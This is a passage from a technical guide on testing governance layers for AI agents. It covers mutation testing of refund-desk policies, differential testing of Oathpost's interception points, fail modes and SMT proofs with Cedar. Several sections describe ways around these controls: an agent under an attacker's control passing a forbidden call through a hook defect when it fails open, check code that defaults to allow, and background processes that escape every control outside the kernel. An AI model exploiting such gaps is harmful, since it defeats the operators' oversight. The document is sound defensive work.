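Catching mutant 11 takes a test that requests a refund of exactly $500 without approval, which the layer must allow. The twin with a smaller amount requests $400, so it misses this mutant. Catching mutant 12 takes a test in which support reads a customer's record and then emails that same customer. The suite already has this test as a twin of its R3 test, so running the twins raises the score to eight without new code.

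| Test to add | Expected decision | Mutant killed |
|---|---|---|
| Payments calls read_customer. | Deny, citing R1 | 5 |
| Payments calls send_email. | Deny, citing R1 | 6 |
| Payments requests $500.01 with no approval. | Deny, citing R2 | 7 |
| Payments requests $500.00 with no approval. | Allow | 11 |
| Support reads a record, then emails that customer. | Allow | 12 |

With these five tests the suite kills all twelve mutants, but the perfect score partly reflects a lucky choice of mutants. None of them makes R2 accept an approval that an agent recorded, and the suite still has no test for that. A thirteenth mutant with this change would survive and lower the score to 92%. To avoid such omissions, the tester can take each condition in each rule and make a mutant that ignores it.

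The expected decisions must also come from the written rules. If somebody had typed $5,000 into the real policy by mistake and the tester copied that policy's decisions into the tests, the suite could kill every mutant of the policy without revealing the mistake.

All twelve mutants change the policy, whereas Shaw mutated the code that enforces it, as the worked case will describe.

### Equivalent mutants

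Suppose a mutant replaces R2's "above $500" with "at least $500.01". If refunds are always in whole cents, the two versions forbid exactly the same refunds, and no test can tell them apart. If the payment service accepts fractions of a cent, R2 forbids a refund of $500.005 but the mutant allows it. The tester therefore can't tell from the policy alone whether this mutant is equivalent.

Each mutant that the tester declares equivalent raises the score. A tester who dismissed mutant 11 as a trivial difference of one cent would report seven of eleven, or 64%, and would never write the $500 test. A second person should check the exclusions, and the report should state how many there are.

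No program can recognise every equivalent mutant of arbitrary software, but policies are often simple enough to check. For R1, a loop can compare the original and the mutant on all twelve cells of the table. For a larger policy, a tool can search for a request on which the two disagree. Such a request proves the mutant isn't equivalent and can go into the suite as the missing test.

### Access-control policies

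*A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies* (Martin and Xie, 2007) adapts mutation testing to policies written in XACML. Its fault model covers slips, such as a mistyped value, and errors of logic. Eight of its eleven mutation operators make some part of the policy apply always or never, one turns a permission into a prohibition or the reverse, and two change how the policy settles conflicts between rules.

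One study made 906 mutants of eleven policies and compared three sets of requests. A request killed a mutant if the mutant's answer to it differed from the original policy's.

| Requests | Average number | Rules covered | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 | 88.8% | 47% |
| A selection from these with the same coverage | 3.6 | 88.8% | 38% |
| Generated to exercise each rule (Cirg) | 5.6 | 98.6% | 59% |

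Cirg's requests covered almost every rule but missed about two in five mutants. Reducing the random requests from 50 to fewer than four did not change coverage, but they killed about a fifth fewer mutants. One policy lowers the first two averages because the random requests never matched any of its rules and killed none of its 82 mutants.

The requests killed less than 11% of the mutants that changed how the policy settles conflicts. These faults may be hard to detect, or many of the mutants may be equivalent. Martin and Xie looked for equivalent mutants with Margrave, a tool that searches for differences between policies. It flagged less than 1% of all mutants as possibly equivalent, but it couldn't analyse some of the conflict settings, so they couldn't determine why so few of these mutants were killed.

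Xu and colleagues collected the scores that other experiments reported for policy-testing methods. Those for five of the methods range from 26% to 100%:

| Method | Scores in earlier experiments | Lowest score on later policies |
|---|---|---|
| Targen (combinations of attribute values) | 75–79% | |
| X-CREATE (requests built from the XML format) | 75–96% | |
| Rule coverage | 50–63.6% | 26% |
| Decision coverage | 62.5–96.6% | 50% |
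| MC/DC | 97.7–100% | 50% |

The experiments used different policies, so the table is not a ranking, and a high score on one policy is weak evidence of a high score on another.

Xu and colleagues also explain why rule coverage does so badly. By their definition, a test that covers a rule makes the rule's condition true. If a mutant makes the condition always true, the test still passes because the rule gives the same result. Only a test that makes the condition false can reveal the change, and MC/DC requires one.

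*Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) includes another operator, which adds a rule for a request that the policy had left to its default. Mutants 1 to 6 add such rules to the refund desk's policy, which denies every unlisted pair by default.

### Permissions that no sentence supports

Added permissions are easy to miss if a tester writes one test for each sentence of a policy. Habib, Zhang and colleagues found this in their own software (*TEXT2NGAC*, 2026). It uses language models to turn written policies into a graph of permissions and prohibitions, and a separate verifier checks the graph against the sentences. To test the verifier, they corrupted graphs from four policy documents in eight ways, producing 918 usable corrupted graphs, or mutants.

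One mutation operator added a permission that was not based on any sentence in the source document. On two of the four documents, the verifier missed all 60 of these mutants because it drew its tests from the sentences, so a permission without a source sentence had no test. The researchers then changed the verifier to require a named source sentence for every permission and prohibition. On the same graphs, this change raised detection of surplus permissions from 0% to 100%. The patched verifier caught 915 of the 918 mutants.

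That total overstates how well the verifier works, because the team had designed each of the eight operators to target one of its checks. So they wrote four more operators based on mistakes their language models had actually made. For three of these, the verifier caught between 96.7% and 99.2% of the mutants. The fourth widened a permission, for example from a patient's ID number to the whole patient record, and the verifier caught only 11 of 120 mutants. The patch didn't help because these mutants still cited a source sentence.

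Across all the mutants, the verifier caught 593 of the 597 that made the policy too strict and all 438 that loosened it in ways its structural checks could detect, but only 69 of the 183 that loosened it in a subtler way. A trial check that looked for a narrower item in the source sentence flagged 114 of the 120 widened permissions, but also flagged 2.3% to 5.3% of correct ones.

At the refund desk, the sentence "Payments may look up orders and issue refunds" suggests two tests, neither of which has the agent try to send an email. Listing the pairs that nobody has allowed, as in R1, produces the email test.

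### Mutating whole agent workflows

Kahani and Bagherzadeh applied mutation testing to the ten multi-agent workflows from their coverage study. The software blocks any call that a workflow forbids, much as a layer enforcing R1 would. They defined fourteen operators:

| What changes | Operators |
|---|---|
| Handovers | Remove, redirect, reverse or add a handover between agents. |
| Tools | Remove an agent's tool, swap it for another, make it fail, or rename it. |
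| Restrictions | Allow a forbidden pair, forbid an allowed pair, or delete a restriction. |
| Agents | Remove an agent, swap two agents' instructions, or erase an agent's instructions. |

The operators produced 1,873 mutants, and capping the number per operator and workflow reduced these to 1,084. Each test was a message in ordinary language to live agents running on GPT-4.1 mini. The experiment took 29,601 agent runs.

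A test could kill a mutant under any of three criteria, which Kahani and Bagherzadeh scored separately:

- **Structure.** The agents used different tools, made different handovers, or ran into different restrictions.
- **Outcome.** A task that used to succeed now ended in a refusal (or the reverse), or the order of the steps changed.
- **Safety.** An agent completed a call that the original workflow forbids.

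The comparison covered four test suites. The developer suite tested the agents within two handovers of the starting point and the tools those agents may use. The random suite tested a 10% sample of the 403 items (agents, allowed tools, forbidden pairs and handovers). For each agent, the task suite had one test for reaching it and, if it had any tools, one for using a tool. The full suite tested all 403 items, including an attempt at every forbidden pair.

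| Suite | Structure (983 mutants) | Outcome (1,010 mutants) | Safety (177 mutants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 71.7% | 72.5% | 55.9% |
| Random | 48.8% | 50.6% | 40.1% |
| Task | 56.0% | 56.3% | 50.3% |
| Full | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The safety column is the most relevant to a governance layer. Of its 177 mutants, 116 allowed a forbidden pair and 61 swapped an agent's tool for one the agent was forbidden to use. The three ordinary suites caught 40% to 56% of them, so roughly half the time someone could have removed a protection without failing a test.

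The full suite was bound to score 100%, however many faults it missed. Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted a mutant as killable only if a test connected with the changed part could kill it, and the full suite contains all of those tests. They describe the full suite as a reference point for measuring the other suites.

The researchers built the ordinary suites from selection rules, as simple stand-ins for tests a development team would write. A team that cared about permissions would probably include some forbidden calls on purpose and do better. The agent model was small and old, and all ten workflows used the same toolkit, so the percentages may not apply to other systems.

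The paper emphasises that deleting a restriction was the hardest fault to detect, with the ordinary suites catching only 19% to 28% of these mutants under the outcome criterion. However, the deletions allowed no forbidden calls, because an agent in the paper's set-up also needs a positive permission to use a tool. The tool therefore remained uncallable, and none of these mutants appears in the safety column. Deleting a sentence that bans triage from refunds would be similarly harmless at the refund desk if default denial still refused the call. The operator that allows a forbidden pair is a better guide to dangerous changes, and the ordinary suites caught 49% to 62% of the mutants it produced under the same criterion.

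Detection also depended on what the agent did. In an airline's customer-service workflow, one mutant allowed the agent that answers common questions to change a passenger's seat, but the agent did so only in some runs. A script that directly attempts each forbidden pair of agent and action should detect this kind of mutant every time, at far lower cost.

### Repeated runs and the majority vote

Because a live agent's behaviour varies between runs, Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each test three times on the original and three times on the mutant. They counted a kill only if at least two of the mutant's runs differed from the original's usual behaviour. If a run differs with probability p, the chance of this is

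3p²(1 − p) + p³.

Suppose an unchanged agent departs from its usual steps in 10% of runs. The majority vote across the three runs would produce a false kill 2.8% of the time, compared with 27.1% if one differing run were enough to count as a kill.

The majority vote is a poor fit for the safety criterion, though. The original workflow blocks every forbidden call, so a single successful one proves that the mutant is looser. If the agent makes the forbidden call in 30% of runs, the majority vote detects the mutant only 21.6% of the time, compared with 65.7% if one success is enough. A tester at the refund desk should use the vote for changes in ordinary behaviour and count any forbidden refund in the ledger as a kill.

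*AgentAssay* proposes a statistical test in place of the vote. One way to kill a mutant is to show that its pass rate differs from the original's by some minimum amount and that the difference is statistically significant. Three runs are too few to show significance. Even if the original passes all three and the mutant fails all three, a standard exact test gives a p-value of 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. *AgentAssay* saves runs by stopping as soon as the result is clear.

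It also assumes that a mutant is equivalent if a set number of runs shows no significant difference. This is risky for prohibitions. A mutant that lets the payments agent send email would look equivalent as long as the agent had no reason to send any. It would then drop out of the total, even though it is the kind of fault the suite should catch. A scripted attempt to send email would reveal the difference in one run.

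### Whether mutants resemble real faults

Killing mutants is useful only if the same tests also catch mistakes people make. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) examined almost 15 million mutants and found that developers who used mutation testing wrote more tests and left fewer mutants alive. Their analysis of past fixes of serious bugs also suggests that mutation testing would have reported surviving mutants in the changes that introduced the bugs, which could have prevented them.

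*Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) summarises earlier studies, which found that carefully selected mutants are a good guide to whether a suite detects real faults. Faults planted by hand were a less reliable guide and could make a suite look worse than it was. The twelve mutants above were picked by hand, so the 58% shouldn't be read as the share of real faults the suite would catch.

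The main objection is that mutation scores may not reflect how well tests detect real faults. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) notes that Papadakis and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two among test suites of similar size. Larger suites kill more mutants and find more bugs, so size may explain much of the apparent relationship. The score also depends on which mutants the total includes. One score in *Oracles That Cannot Fail* rises from 26% to 41% when the total excludes mutants in code that no test runs.

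These findings are compatible. The score is a poor way to grade a test suite or compare two suites, but each survivor still identifies a specific change that the tests would miss, so the $500.01 test is worth having whether or not the 58% score predicts anything.

All of that evidence comes from ordinary software. Hill's study is closer to a governance layer because it concerns refusals. Hill's program rejects bundles of evidence whose claims don't match their files. Hill disabled its 112 refusal statements one at a time, and the tests caught the change in only 37 cases (33%). After Hill fixed four known defects and tested the fixes, the tests caught 39 of 119, still 33%. Writing a test for each refusal that could be disabled unnoticed raised this to 112 of 119.

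Hill had found the four defects by hand, and each was a way to forge a bundle. Three fell in classes of refusal that the tests had failed to protect. The fourth exploited a missing check, so there was no refusal for a mutation to delete. This is a small sample from one person's program, but the fourth defect points to a general limit, since mutating the existing rules won't reveal a rule that nobody wrote, such as one to stop the two refunds of $450.

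### Which mutants to run first

Scripted tests are cheap enough to run on every mutant. The refund desk now has twelve mutants and twelve tests, so testing every mutant takes 144 runs, none of which uses a model. With live agents and each test run three times per mutant, it would take 432 runs and cost $864 at $2 a run.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh saved money by running each mutant only on tests connected with the part it changed. At the refund desk, this would mean running the six R1 mutants on the six R1 tests, the four R2 mutants on the four R2 tests, and the two R3 mutants on the two R3 tests. That would reduce the number of combinations from 144 to 56 and the cost from $864 to $336. The shortcut misses any mutant that only an unrelated test would kill, so it can make the suite look slightly worse than it is.

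The best mutants to run first are those that delete a whole prohibition or allow a forbidden pair. If no test fails when R2 is deleted, none will fail when its limit is raised or its check on approvals is removed, so the tester can write the missing test before running those mutants. Conversely, if a test with a $900 refund kills the mutant with the $5,000 limit, it will also kill the one without R2. A tester who already trusts the suite can therefore begin with the subtler mutants and skip the deletions they make redundant.

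The tester should next run mutants that ignore one condition of a rule, starting with those that could do the most damage. A mutant that accepts the payments agent's own approval would remove any limit on what the agent can pay out, so it should run before one that lets the agent read a customer's record. Mutants that slightly change a limit come after these. Each rule also needs at least one mutant that makes it stricter, or the tester won't know whether the permitted twins work.

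Random sampling is an alternative for large sets. Martin and Xie cite a study of ordinary programs in which a 10% sample of the mutants was only 16% less effective than the full set. They also cite a study in which five of 22 operators did almost as well as all of them, with a quarter of the work or less. But a 10% sample at the refund desk would be a single mutant, and even in a larger system the sample could easily leave out the mutant that removes the approval check. It is safer to run every mutant that could let money or customer data out, and to sample only from the rest.

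## A worked case: one policy enforced at four points

Mutating the refund desk's policy shows whether the tests would notice a weakened rule, but it doesn't test the code that carries each call to the decision point and acts on the answer. Shaw tested that code in Oathpost, the governance layer with four interception points. An Oathpost operator writes a policy once and expects a prohibition to have the same effect at all four points, and Shaw measured whether it does.

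### One decision point, two policy engines

The tool wrapper, the gateway, the network proxy and the coding agent's hook all send their requests to the same decision point. Any difference between them must therefore come from what each sends or what it does with the answer. They can't all send the same information. For example, the gateway takes the caller's identity from its own settings, while the hook has only what the coding agent reports.

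The decision point evaluates every request twice, once with a Python program and once with Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine with its own rule language. If the two engines disagree about which rules a call breaks, the decision point returns an error instead of a decision. Oathpost compares its engines on every live request, whereas Disselkoen and colleagues compared Cedar's engine with its model only during testing.

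### Differential testing

In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) draws on experience with C compilers to describe the method Shaw used. The tester gives the same program to several compilers and compares the results. Nobody has to work out the right answer beforehand, so a computer can generate millions of tests, and people examine only those where the results differ. One compiler rejected the valid expression 1==1==1. A difference isn't always a bug, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler.

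If the refund desk's wrapper denies an unapproved $900 refund and its gateway allows it, comparing their decisions shows that one of them is wrong, but if both allow it, the comparison reveals no error.

The overall rate of agreement can also mislead. *Brain API* (2026) compares a policy checker with Cedar's reference engine on 81 requests, and the two agreed on 78. But Cedar denied 71 of the 81, so a checker that denied everything would have agreed on 88%. Separating the results by decision is more informative because it shows that the checker matched all 71 denials but only seven of the ten permissions. All three errors were wrongful refusals, which are safer than wrongful permissions.

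### The test set-up

Oathpost comes with 186 test cases, which together break 25 rules. Many include the expected decision and reasons. Six depend on spending totals that only the decision point calculates, so Shaw could send only the other 180 through the interception points.

Shaw then generated 1,360 more cases by combining rules with awkward inputs, such as look-alike letters, text where a rule expects a number, and different spellings of a network address. The largest group, with 720 cases, covers every combination of four network policies, 30 address spellings and six paths. The generated cases have no expected answer and test only whether the interception points agree with each other and whether the engines agree with each other.

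A small program called an adapter feeds each case to an interception point. For the wrapper, which serves as the baseline, the adapter sends the request that the wrapper would build. For the other three, it drives the real product code. The tests then gather evidence from four places:

- a recorder on the link to the decision point, which keeps the exact request and answer;
- a dummy target, which logs whether the tool ran;
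- the audit log, which should hold one matching decision for the call;
- the reply that the caller received.

The dummy target can reveal a fault that checking the decision alone would miss. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 open-source agent systems and found such a fault in Skyvern, which operates web browsers. Its policy engine denied a forbidden click in every test run, but the code that performs clicks never read the decision.

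The interception points must agree on whether to allow or deny a call, on the verdict for every rule, in order, and on any changes the decision point makes to the arguments, such as removing an access key. Each role also has an enforcing and an observing version, which must get the same decision and differ only in whether a denied call runs.

### 1,865 agreements and one defect

Shaw ran the full set three times, with identical outcomes. These are the results of comparing each interception point with the wrapper on the 1,540 cases that the decision point could evaluate:

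| Interception point | Same result | Different result | Could not carry the case | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 345 | 0 | 1,195 | 0 |
| Network proxy | 1,173 | 0 | 367 | 0 |
| Coding agent's hook | 347 | 0 | 1,188 | 5 |

That makes 1,865 comparisons per run, none of which showed a difference. Shaw also sent the wrapper's requests again, changing only the interception point's label. The decisions stayed the same in all 1,540 cases, so the decision point doesn't treat any interception point specially.

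The five cases without a decision come from a single defect. The hook measures the size of a call's arguments before it consults the decision point. Its measuring routine can't process a certain class of valid values, and the hook assumes the arguments are too large whenever the routine fails. It then stops without consulting the decision point, which would have accepted these values as input and denied the calls. The other three interception points got a denial for the same five cases.

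To see the effect, Shaw ran the hook alone against a stand-in decision point that would deny every call. In a fail-closed session, the hook refused the call but gave the wrong reason and left no record of a decision. It would also refuse a legitimate call with such a value. In a fail-open session, the hook returned no verdict and only added one to a count of missing decisions. The coding agent's own permission settings then determine whether the call runs.

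Oathpost's enforcing roles fail open by default, and the agent chooses the arguments, so an agent under an attacker's control could get a forbidden call past the hook by including one value that triggers the defect. If Oathpost always failed closed, the defect would only be a nuisance. At the refund desk, a gateway with the same fault could let a $900 refund through even with R2 intact, the decision point running and both engines correct.

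The packaged cases contained no value of this class, and an earlier check of such values had compared only the wrapper and the proxy. The defect was also outside the code that translates calls into requests, which is the code a tester would probably look at first. Shaw recommends reviewing every check that runs before the decision point, because each is based on its own assumptions about what the decision point will accept.

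### Testing fail-open and fail-closed behaviour

In a companion study, Shaw tested the fail modes directly. A test program called a tool through Oathpost's wrapper for a minute at a time. Twenty seconds in, Shaw killed one component, and restarted it twenty seconds later. Half of the calls came from a fail-closed enforcing role and half from a fail-open observing role. Over five runs of each condition, there were 17,810 calls:

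| Component killed | Fail-closed: ran | Fail-closed: refused | Fail-open: ran | Fail-open: ran without a decision in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Database | 1,984 | 199 | 1,888 | 62 |
| Decision point | 1,797 | 60 | 1,770 | 41 |
| Store of call counts | 2,018 | 105 | 1,989 | 65 |

Both modes worked as intended. Every fail-closed call that ran had a recorded permission, and every fail-open call that ran had either a recorded decision or a marker showing that no decision had arrived.

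In the last row, the decision point was slow rather than dead. It decided those 65 calls, but only after the wrapper had stopped waiting, so each call has both a decision and a marker. An auditor who counted governed and ungoverned calls separately would count each of them twice.

Losing the store of call counts also disables some rules. Unless a role is both enforcing and fail-closed, the decision point continues with every count set to zero and marks the affected rules "not evaluated". If the refund desk kept its history of record reads in such a store and handled the loss of that store the same way, R3 would allow the support agent to email a courier right after reading a customer's record.

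All 3,000 of the fail-closed role's calls ran when nothing was broken, so they were all calls that the policy allows. The most useful test for the refund desk is a forbidden call during an outage. The tester stops the decision point and has the payments agent request $900 without approval. The ledger should stay empty if the desk fails closed, while a fail-open desk is expected to send the $900 and leave a marker. The fail-open test is also worth writing because it shows whoever chose that setting what it permits.

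A governance layer can end up without a decision for reasons other than an outage. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which screens prompts to coding agents for confidential data, lists four conditions under which it blocks: a timeout, a reply it can't parse, a service error, and an answer it doesn't recognise. Each needs its own test because the code may handle each one separately.

Weng and colleagues describe a flaw in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. An optional check asks a model whether a tool call complies with a policy, but returns "allow" if the reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails. Two later safeguards would refuse the call if the check reported an error, but they never act because the check returns "allow" instead. A test that only stops the later safeguards from receiving an answer would miss this flaw. Weng and colleagues found 146 places, in 30 of the 40 systems,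 where code accepted a default or passed on a failure as a normal result. They judged only 23 of these technically exploitable.

### Cases that an interception point cannot carry

The hook could not express 1,188 of the 1,540 cases (77%). Before sending anything, the adapter checks whether the interception point can express the whole case. If it can't, the suite reports the case as "not expressible", with a reason, and never counts it as agreement.

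Excluding such cases and the five that got no decision would raise the hook's agreement rate from 23% (347 of 1,540) to 100% (347 of 347).

A tester might also make a case fit by removing whatever the interception point can't send. Suppose a case concerns a forbidden web address, and the tester deletes the address from both the hook's version and the wrapper's. The hook and the wrapper would probably give the same result, but the call would no longer test the rule.

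Most of the hook's missing cases come from how the tests were set up. The hook can work out a file path or web address when the coding agent uses its own file and web tools, but Shaw's adapter presented every tool as an outside service, so the hook carried only 3 of the 859 cases about destinations. Shaw attributes 857 of the hook's 1,188 missing cases to this set-up, and 878 of the gateway's 1,195 to similar choices. All 367 of the proxy's missing cases come from limits of the proxy itself. This breakdown comes from reading the code, so a better adapter might change it.

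Who has to act depends on whether the limit is in the adapter or the product. An adapter limit calls for better tests, while a product limit means that some rules can't work at that interception point and the operator has to enforce them elsewhere.

This can happen unnoticed with Oathpost's destination rules. Suppose the policy lets an agent send data only to one approved server. A gateway without settings for each tool's destination sends the decision point a request with no destination. The decision point then marks the rule "not applicable" and allows the call, even though the rule is an allowlist. This is the expected result in two packaged cases, and the wrapper, the gateway and the hook all produce it.

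The tests therefore pass, even though an operator who relies on that gateway has no control over where data goes. The audit log shows that the rule didn't apply, but someone has to check it. At the refund desk, the same design would make R3 useless at any interception point that didn't pass on an email's recipient. A negative test of R3 at each point would catch this, but comparing the points with each other would miss it if they all left the recipient out.

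### What the tests could detect

Shaw next broke the interception points on purpose. Each of 30 runs injected one of ten kinds of fault into every call at the gateway, the proxy or the hook. The faults included forwarding a denied call, removing the arguments from the request, and reporting the opposite decision. Some faults can't affect some cases. For example, a fault that forwards denied calls changes nothing when the layer allows the call. The suite flagged all 2,660 combinations of case and fault in which the fault could make a difference, and it flagged nothing in a run without faults.

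The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the faults came from the suite's own self-test. How the suite detected them is more informative. Removing the request's arguments could matter in 217 cases, and comparing outcomes exposed the removal in 120 of them. In the other 97, the outcome stayed the same, and only the recorder showed that the arguments were missing.

Suppose the refund desk's gateway drops the order number from a $400 refund request. R2 allows the refund with or without the number, so a test that checks only the decision passes. If the shop later bans refunds larger than the order, the gateway can't enforce the new rule because the decision point doesn't receive the order number. A tester who compares the recorded request with the original call finds the fault before any rule depends on the order number.

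Shaw also made 149 mutants of the code at the gateway, the proxy and the hook. The suite noticed 76 of them:

- 55 produced no decision, mostly because they deleted a field that the decision point requires;
- 13 changed a decision, a rule's verdict or what happened to the call;
- 8 showed up only in the recorded evidence, including one that ran a tool with its original arguments after the decision point had changed them.

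The other 73 survived. Shaw read the code to sort them and found that many were in code the adapters never reach, or in fields no rule uses. Two groups exposed real gaps in the packaged cases. The gateway and the proxy could lose the field that records whose authority a call is made on, and the gateway could lose the fields that record who delegated the task. The generated cases do catch the loss of the authority field. At the refund desk, the equivalent fault would be a gateway that dropped the name of whoever recorded an approval.

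### Two engines that are wrong together

Of 350 mutants of the policy engines and the code they share, 343 loaded and gave a result:

| Strongest sign of the change | Mutants |
|---|---|
| The engines disagree about which rules a call breaks. | 228 (66%) |
| An engine fails, or the policy won't compile. | 17 (5%) |
| The engines disagree only about changes to a call's arguments. | 7 (2%) |
| The engines agree, but their shared answer differs from a case's expected result. | 5 (1%) |
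| None: every case gives the same result as before. | 86 (25%) |

In the first row, the live decision point would return an error and no decision. Shaw describes this as failing closed, but the interception point then applies the role's fail mode. With the default setting, the call would run when the two engines disagree, so comparing them protects an operator only if the operator has chosen fail-closed.

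The seven mutants in the third row point to a gap in the live check, which compares which rules were broken but ignores changes to arguments. If a fault stopped the Python engine from removing an access key, the decision point would still allow the call with the key in it.

The fourth row shows why two engines can agree on a wrong answer. Both rely on the same helper code to interpret things like network addresses and file paths. If a helper misreads an address, both engines apply their rules to the wrong address and reach the same wrong decision. Five mutants of the helpers had this effect, and only an expected result written by a person caught them. Another 38 of the 108 helper mutants survived every test, though some of those don't change behaviour.

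The generated cases help little here because they have no expected results. Adding all 1,360 raised the number of engine mutants detected from 243 to 249. They were more useful for finding the hook's defect, where one interception point differed from the others.

Sharing no code would reduce the problem but not remove it. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 students write the same program separately, then ran all the versions on a million inputs (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Each version was highly reliable, but they failed together much more often than they would have if their faults were independent. On some inputs, eight versions failed at once.

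Coding agents show the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents. On 429 of the million inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

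A second engine is therefore worth having, but its agreement with the first is weaker evidence than it appears, because two programmers can make the same mistake when a rule is ambiguous. If R2 said only "without a human approval", both could write engines that accept an approval given for a different order.

### How far the results reach

Shaw designed Oathpost, built it, wrote its tests, chose the faults and analysed the results. The cases are synthetic, the policy exists only for testing, and no real coding agent took part. Others can recompute the figures from the published data, but they can't repeat the experiments until Oathpost's source code is public. The 1,865 agreements are good evidence about this version of Oathpost on these inputs, but little evidence about other products. The defect is stronger evidence, because one example is enough to prove that a correct policy and a correct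 decision point don't guarantee enforcement.

The study also assumes that every action passes through an interception point. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026) examine that assumption by comparing a control's log with what the operating system's kernel observed. They list 15 routes by which an agent can act and conclude that five avoid every kind of control outside the kernel. One is a background process that keeps running after the call that started it has ended. Their experiments covered four of the routes, and the rest of the analysis is theoretical.

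*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) presents a protocol designed to solve both problems. The protocol lists every route to an effect, translates each request into a common form, and checks the authorisation again just before the effect happens. Its proofs hold only for a fixed deployment with a complete list of routes, so an operator would still need to test that list.

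### Repeating the study at the refund desk

A team could apply Shaw's method to the refund desk's wrapper and gateway as follows:

1. List the facts that each rule needs, and check which interception points can send them. R2 needs the amount and the order number, and R3 needs the recipient and the session.
2. Put a recorder between each interception point and the decision point, and replace the payment and mail services with dummies that log what they receive.
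3. Write cases with expected decisions taken from the shop's rules, then generate others with awkward values and no expected decision.
4. Send every case through both points. Compare the agent's original call with the request that the decision point judged and, if the layer allowed it, with the call that reached the tool.
5. Require exactly one recorded decision per call, even for refusals. This would have exposed the hook's defect in a fail-closed session, where the call was correctly stopped.
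6. Keep the cases that a point can't carry in the total, and note whether the product or the test set-up is responsible.
7. Repeat the forbidden calls with the decision point stopped, frozen, slow and returning nonsense, using production's fail mode.
8. Mutate the interception code, the engines and anything the engines share.

On Shaw's laptop, the packaged cases took one or two minutes and the full set took about twelve, so a team could run both after every change. The 499 mutants took about eight hours of computing time, so they are better suited to a weekly run.

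## What a result of zero violations shows

"No violations" can describe three kinds of evidence. A proof covers every request that a policy can receive. A sample covers the requests somebody drew, and supports a claim about others like them. A search by an adversary covers whatever that adversary tried. This is what each would support for R2:

| Clean result | What it supports | How $900 could still go out |
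|---|---|---|
| Proof | The policy allows no refund above $500 without a valid approval. | The gateway misreports the amount, or somebody forges the approval. |
| Sample of 3,000 forbidden refunds | The layer probably lets through fewer than 1 in 1,000 refunds of the kinds tested. | The request is of a kind the sample didn't contain. |
| Search by an adversary | An attacker with that skill and budget found no way through. | Somebody better, or more patient, tries. |

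### Turning a policy into a formula

Suppose the policy allows a refund when

allow = (amount ≤ 500) or (the approval names this refund and a human recorded it).

The refunds that R2 forbids are those where

forbidden = (amount > 500) and not (the approval names this refund and a human recorded it).

If some request makes both "allow" and "forbidden" true, the policy allows a request it should forbid. An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver is a program that searches for such a request by working on the conditions, without trying each amount. Here, the first half of "allow" requires an amount of at most 500, but "forbidden" requires one above 500. The second half of "allow" also contradicts "forbidden". The solver therefore reports that the combination is unsatisfiable, which proves that no request is both allowed and forbidden, whatever its amount or approval.

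If somebody had typed $5,000 in the policy, the solver would return a counterexample, such as a $501 refund with no approval. The tester could send that request to the layer as a negative test.

No procedure can confirm the safety of every safe program, but a policy can be much simpler than a program. Amazon's policy language Cedar has no loops, and *Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduced it, shows that Cedar policies always translate into formulas that a solver can in principle decide.

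A mistake in the translation would make the proof worthless, so Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, proved the translation correct in Lean. The result works in both directions. If the analysis finds no forbidden request, none exists, and if it reports one, that request is real. The framework took 663 hours, three quarters of them spent on proofs. After that, Torlak could build and prove five analyses in one working day. They check whether a set of policies:

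- denies every request;
- allows every request;
- allows only requests that a second set also allows;
- allows exactly the same requests as a second set;
- has no allowed request in common with a second set.

The last one fits R2. The tester writes a second policy that permits exactly the refunds R2 forbids, then checks that no request is permitted by both policies. The check is fast enough to run on every edit. On eight example applications, a typical query took less than 60 milliseconds to generate and solve, and the tool found possible authoring mistakes in three of the applications.

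The proofs assume that the solver is correct and the inputs are well formed. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, runs a rewritten version in production and tests it against the proved version every day. The daily tests are good practice, but they don't prove that the production code is correct.

### The checks in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AWS sells a governance layer built on this analysis, which became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The layer sits at a gateway between agents and tools and denies every call that no rule permits.

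AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes two rounds of checks. The first happens when a model translates a rule described in English into Cedar. The service compares the result with the tools' definitions, then looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain a condition that can never hold. The second happens when somebody attaches policies to a gateway. The service analyses the whole set together, and if the service finds a logical error, the operation fails.

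One example is a refund rule that can never allow anything because its author wrote "and" instead of "or", requiring a customer to be in both the Gold and Platinum tiers at once. Another rule permits discounts on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, so it covers every order. A third mistake shows up only when the rules are considered together. One rule permits Gold customers' refunds below $100, and another forbids Gold and Platinum customers' refunds below $500. In Cedar, a prohibition overrides a permission, so no Gold customer gets a refund.

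AWS says that the checks significantly improve the accuracy of rules written by a model, but gives no figure.

None of these checks would catch a limit of $5,000 entered in R2 by mistake. A rule with the wrong limit still allows some refunds and denies others, so it is logically consistent. The solver can detect the error only by comparing the rule with a statement of what R2 forbids or with the previous version of the policy.

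Comparing versions takes less work. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents a free tool that labels a new set of policies as equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. Incomparable means that each set allows something the other doesn't. The labels are useful because people misread edits. In one of AWS's examples, somebody adds a condition to the exception in a discount rule. The exception then applies to fewer orders, so the rule allows discounts it used to block, even though the longer exception looks stricter. Raising R2's limit to $5,000 would be labeled "more permissive", and the shop could require a second person to approve every change with that label.

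### Rules that depend on history

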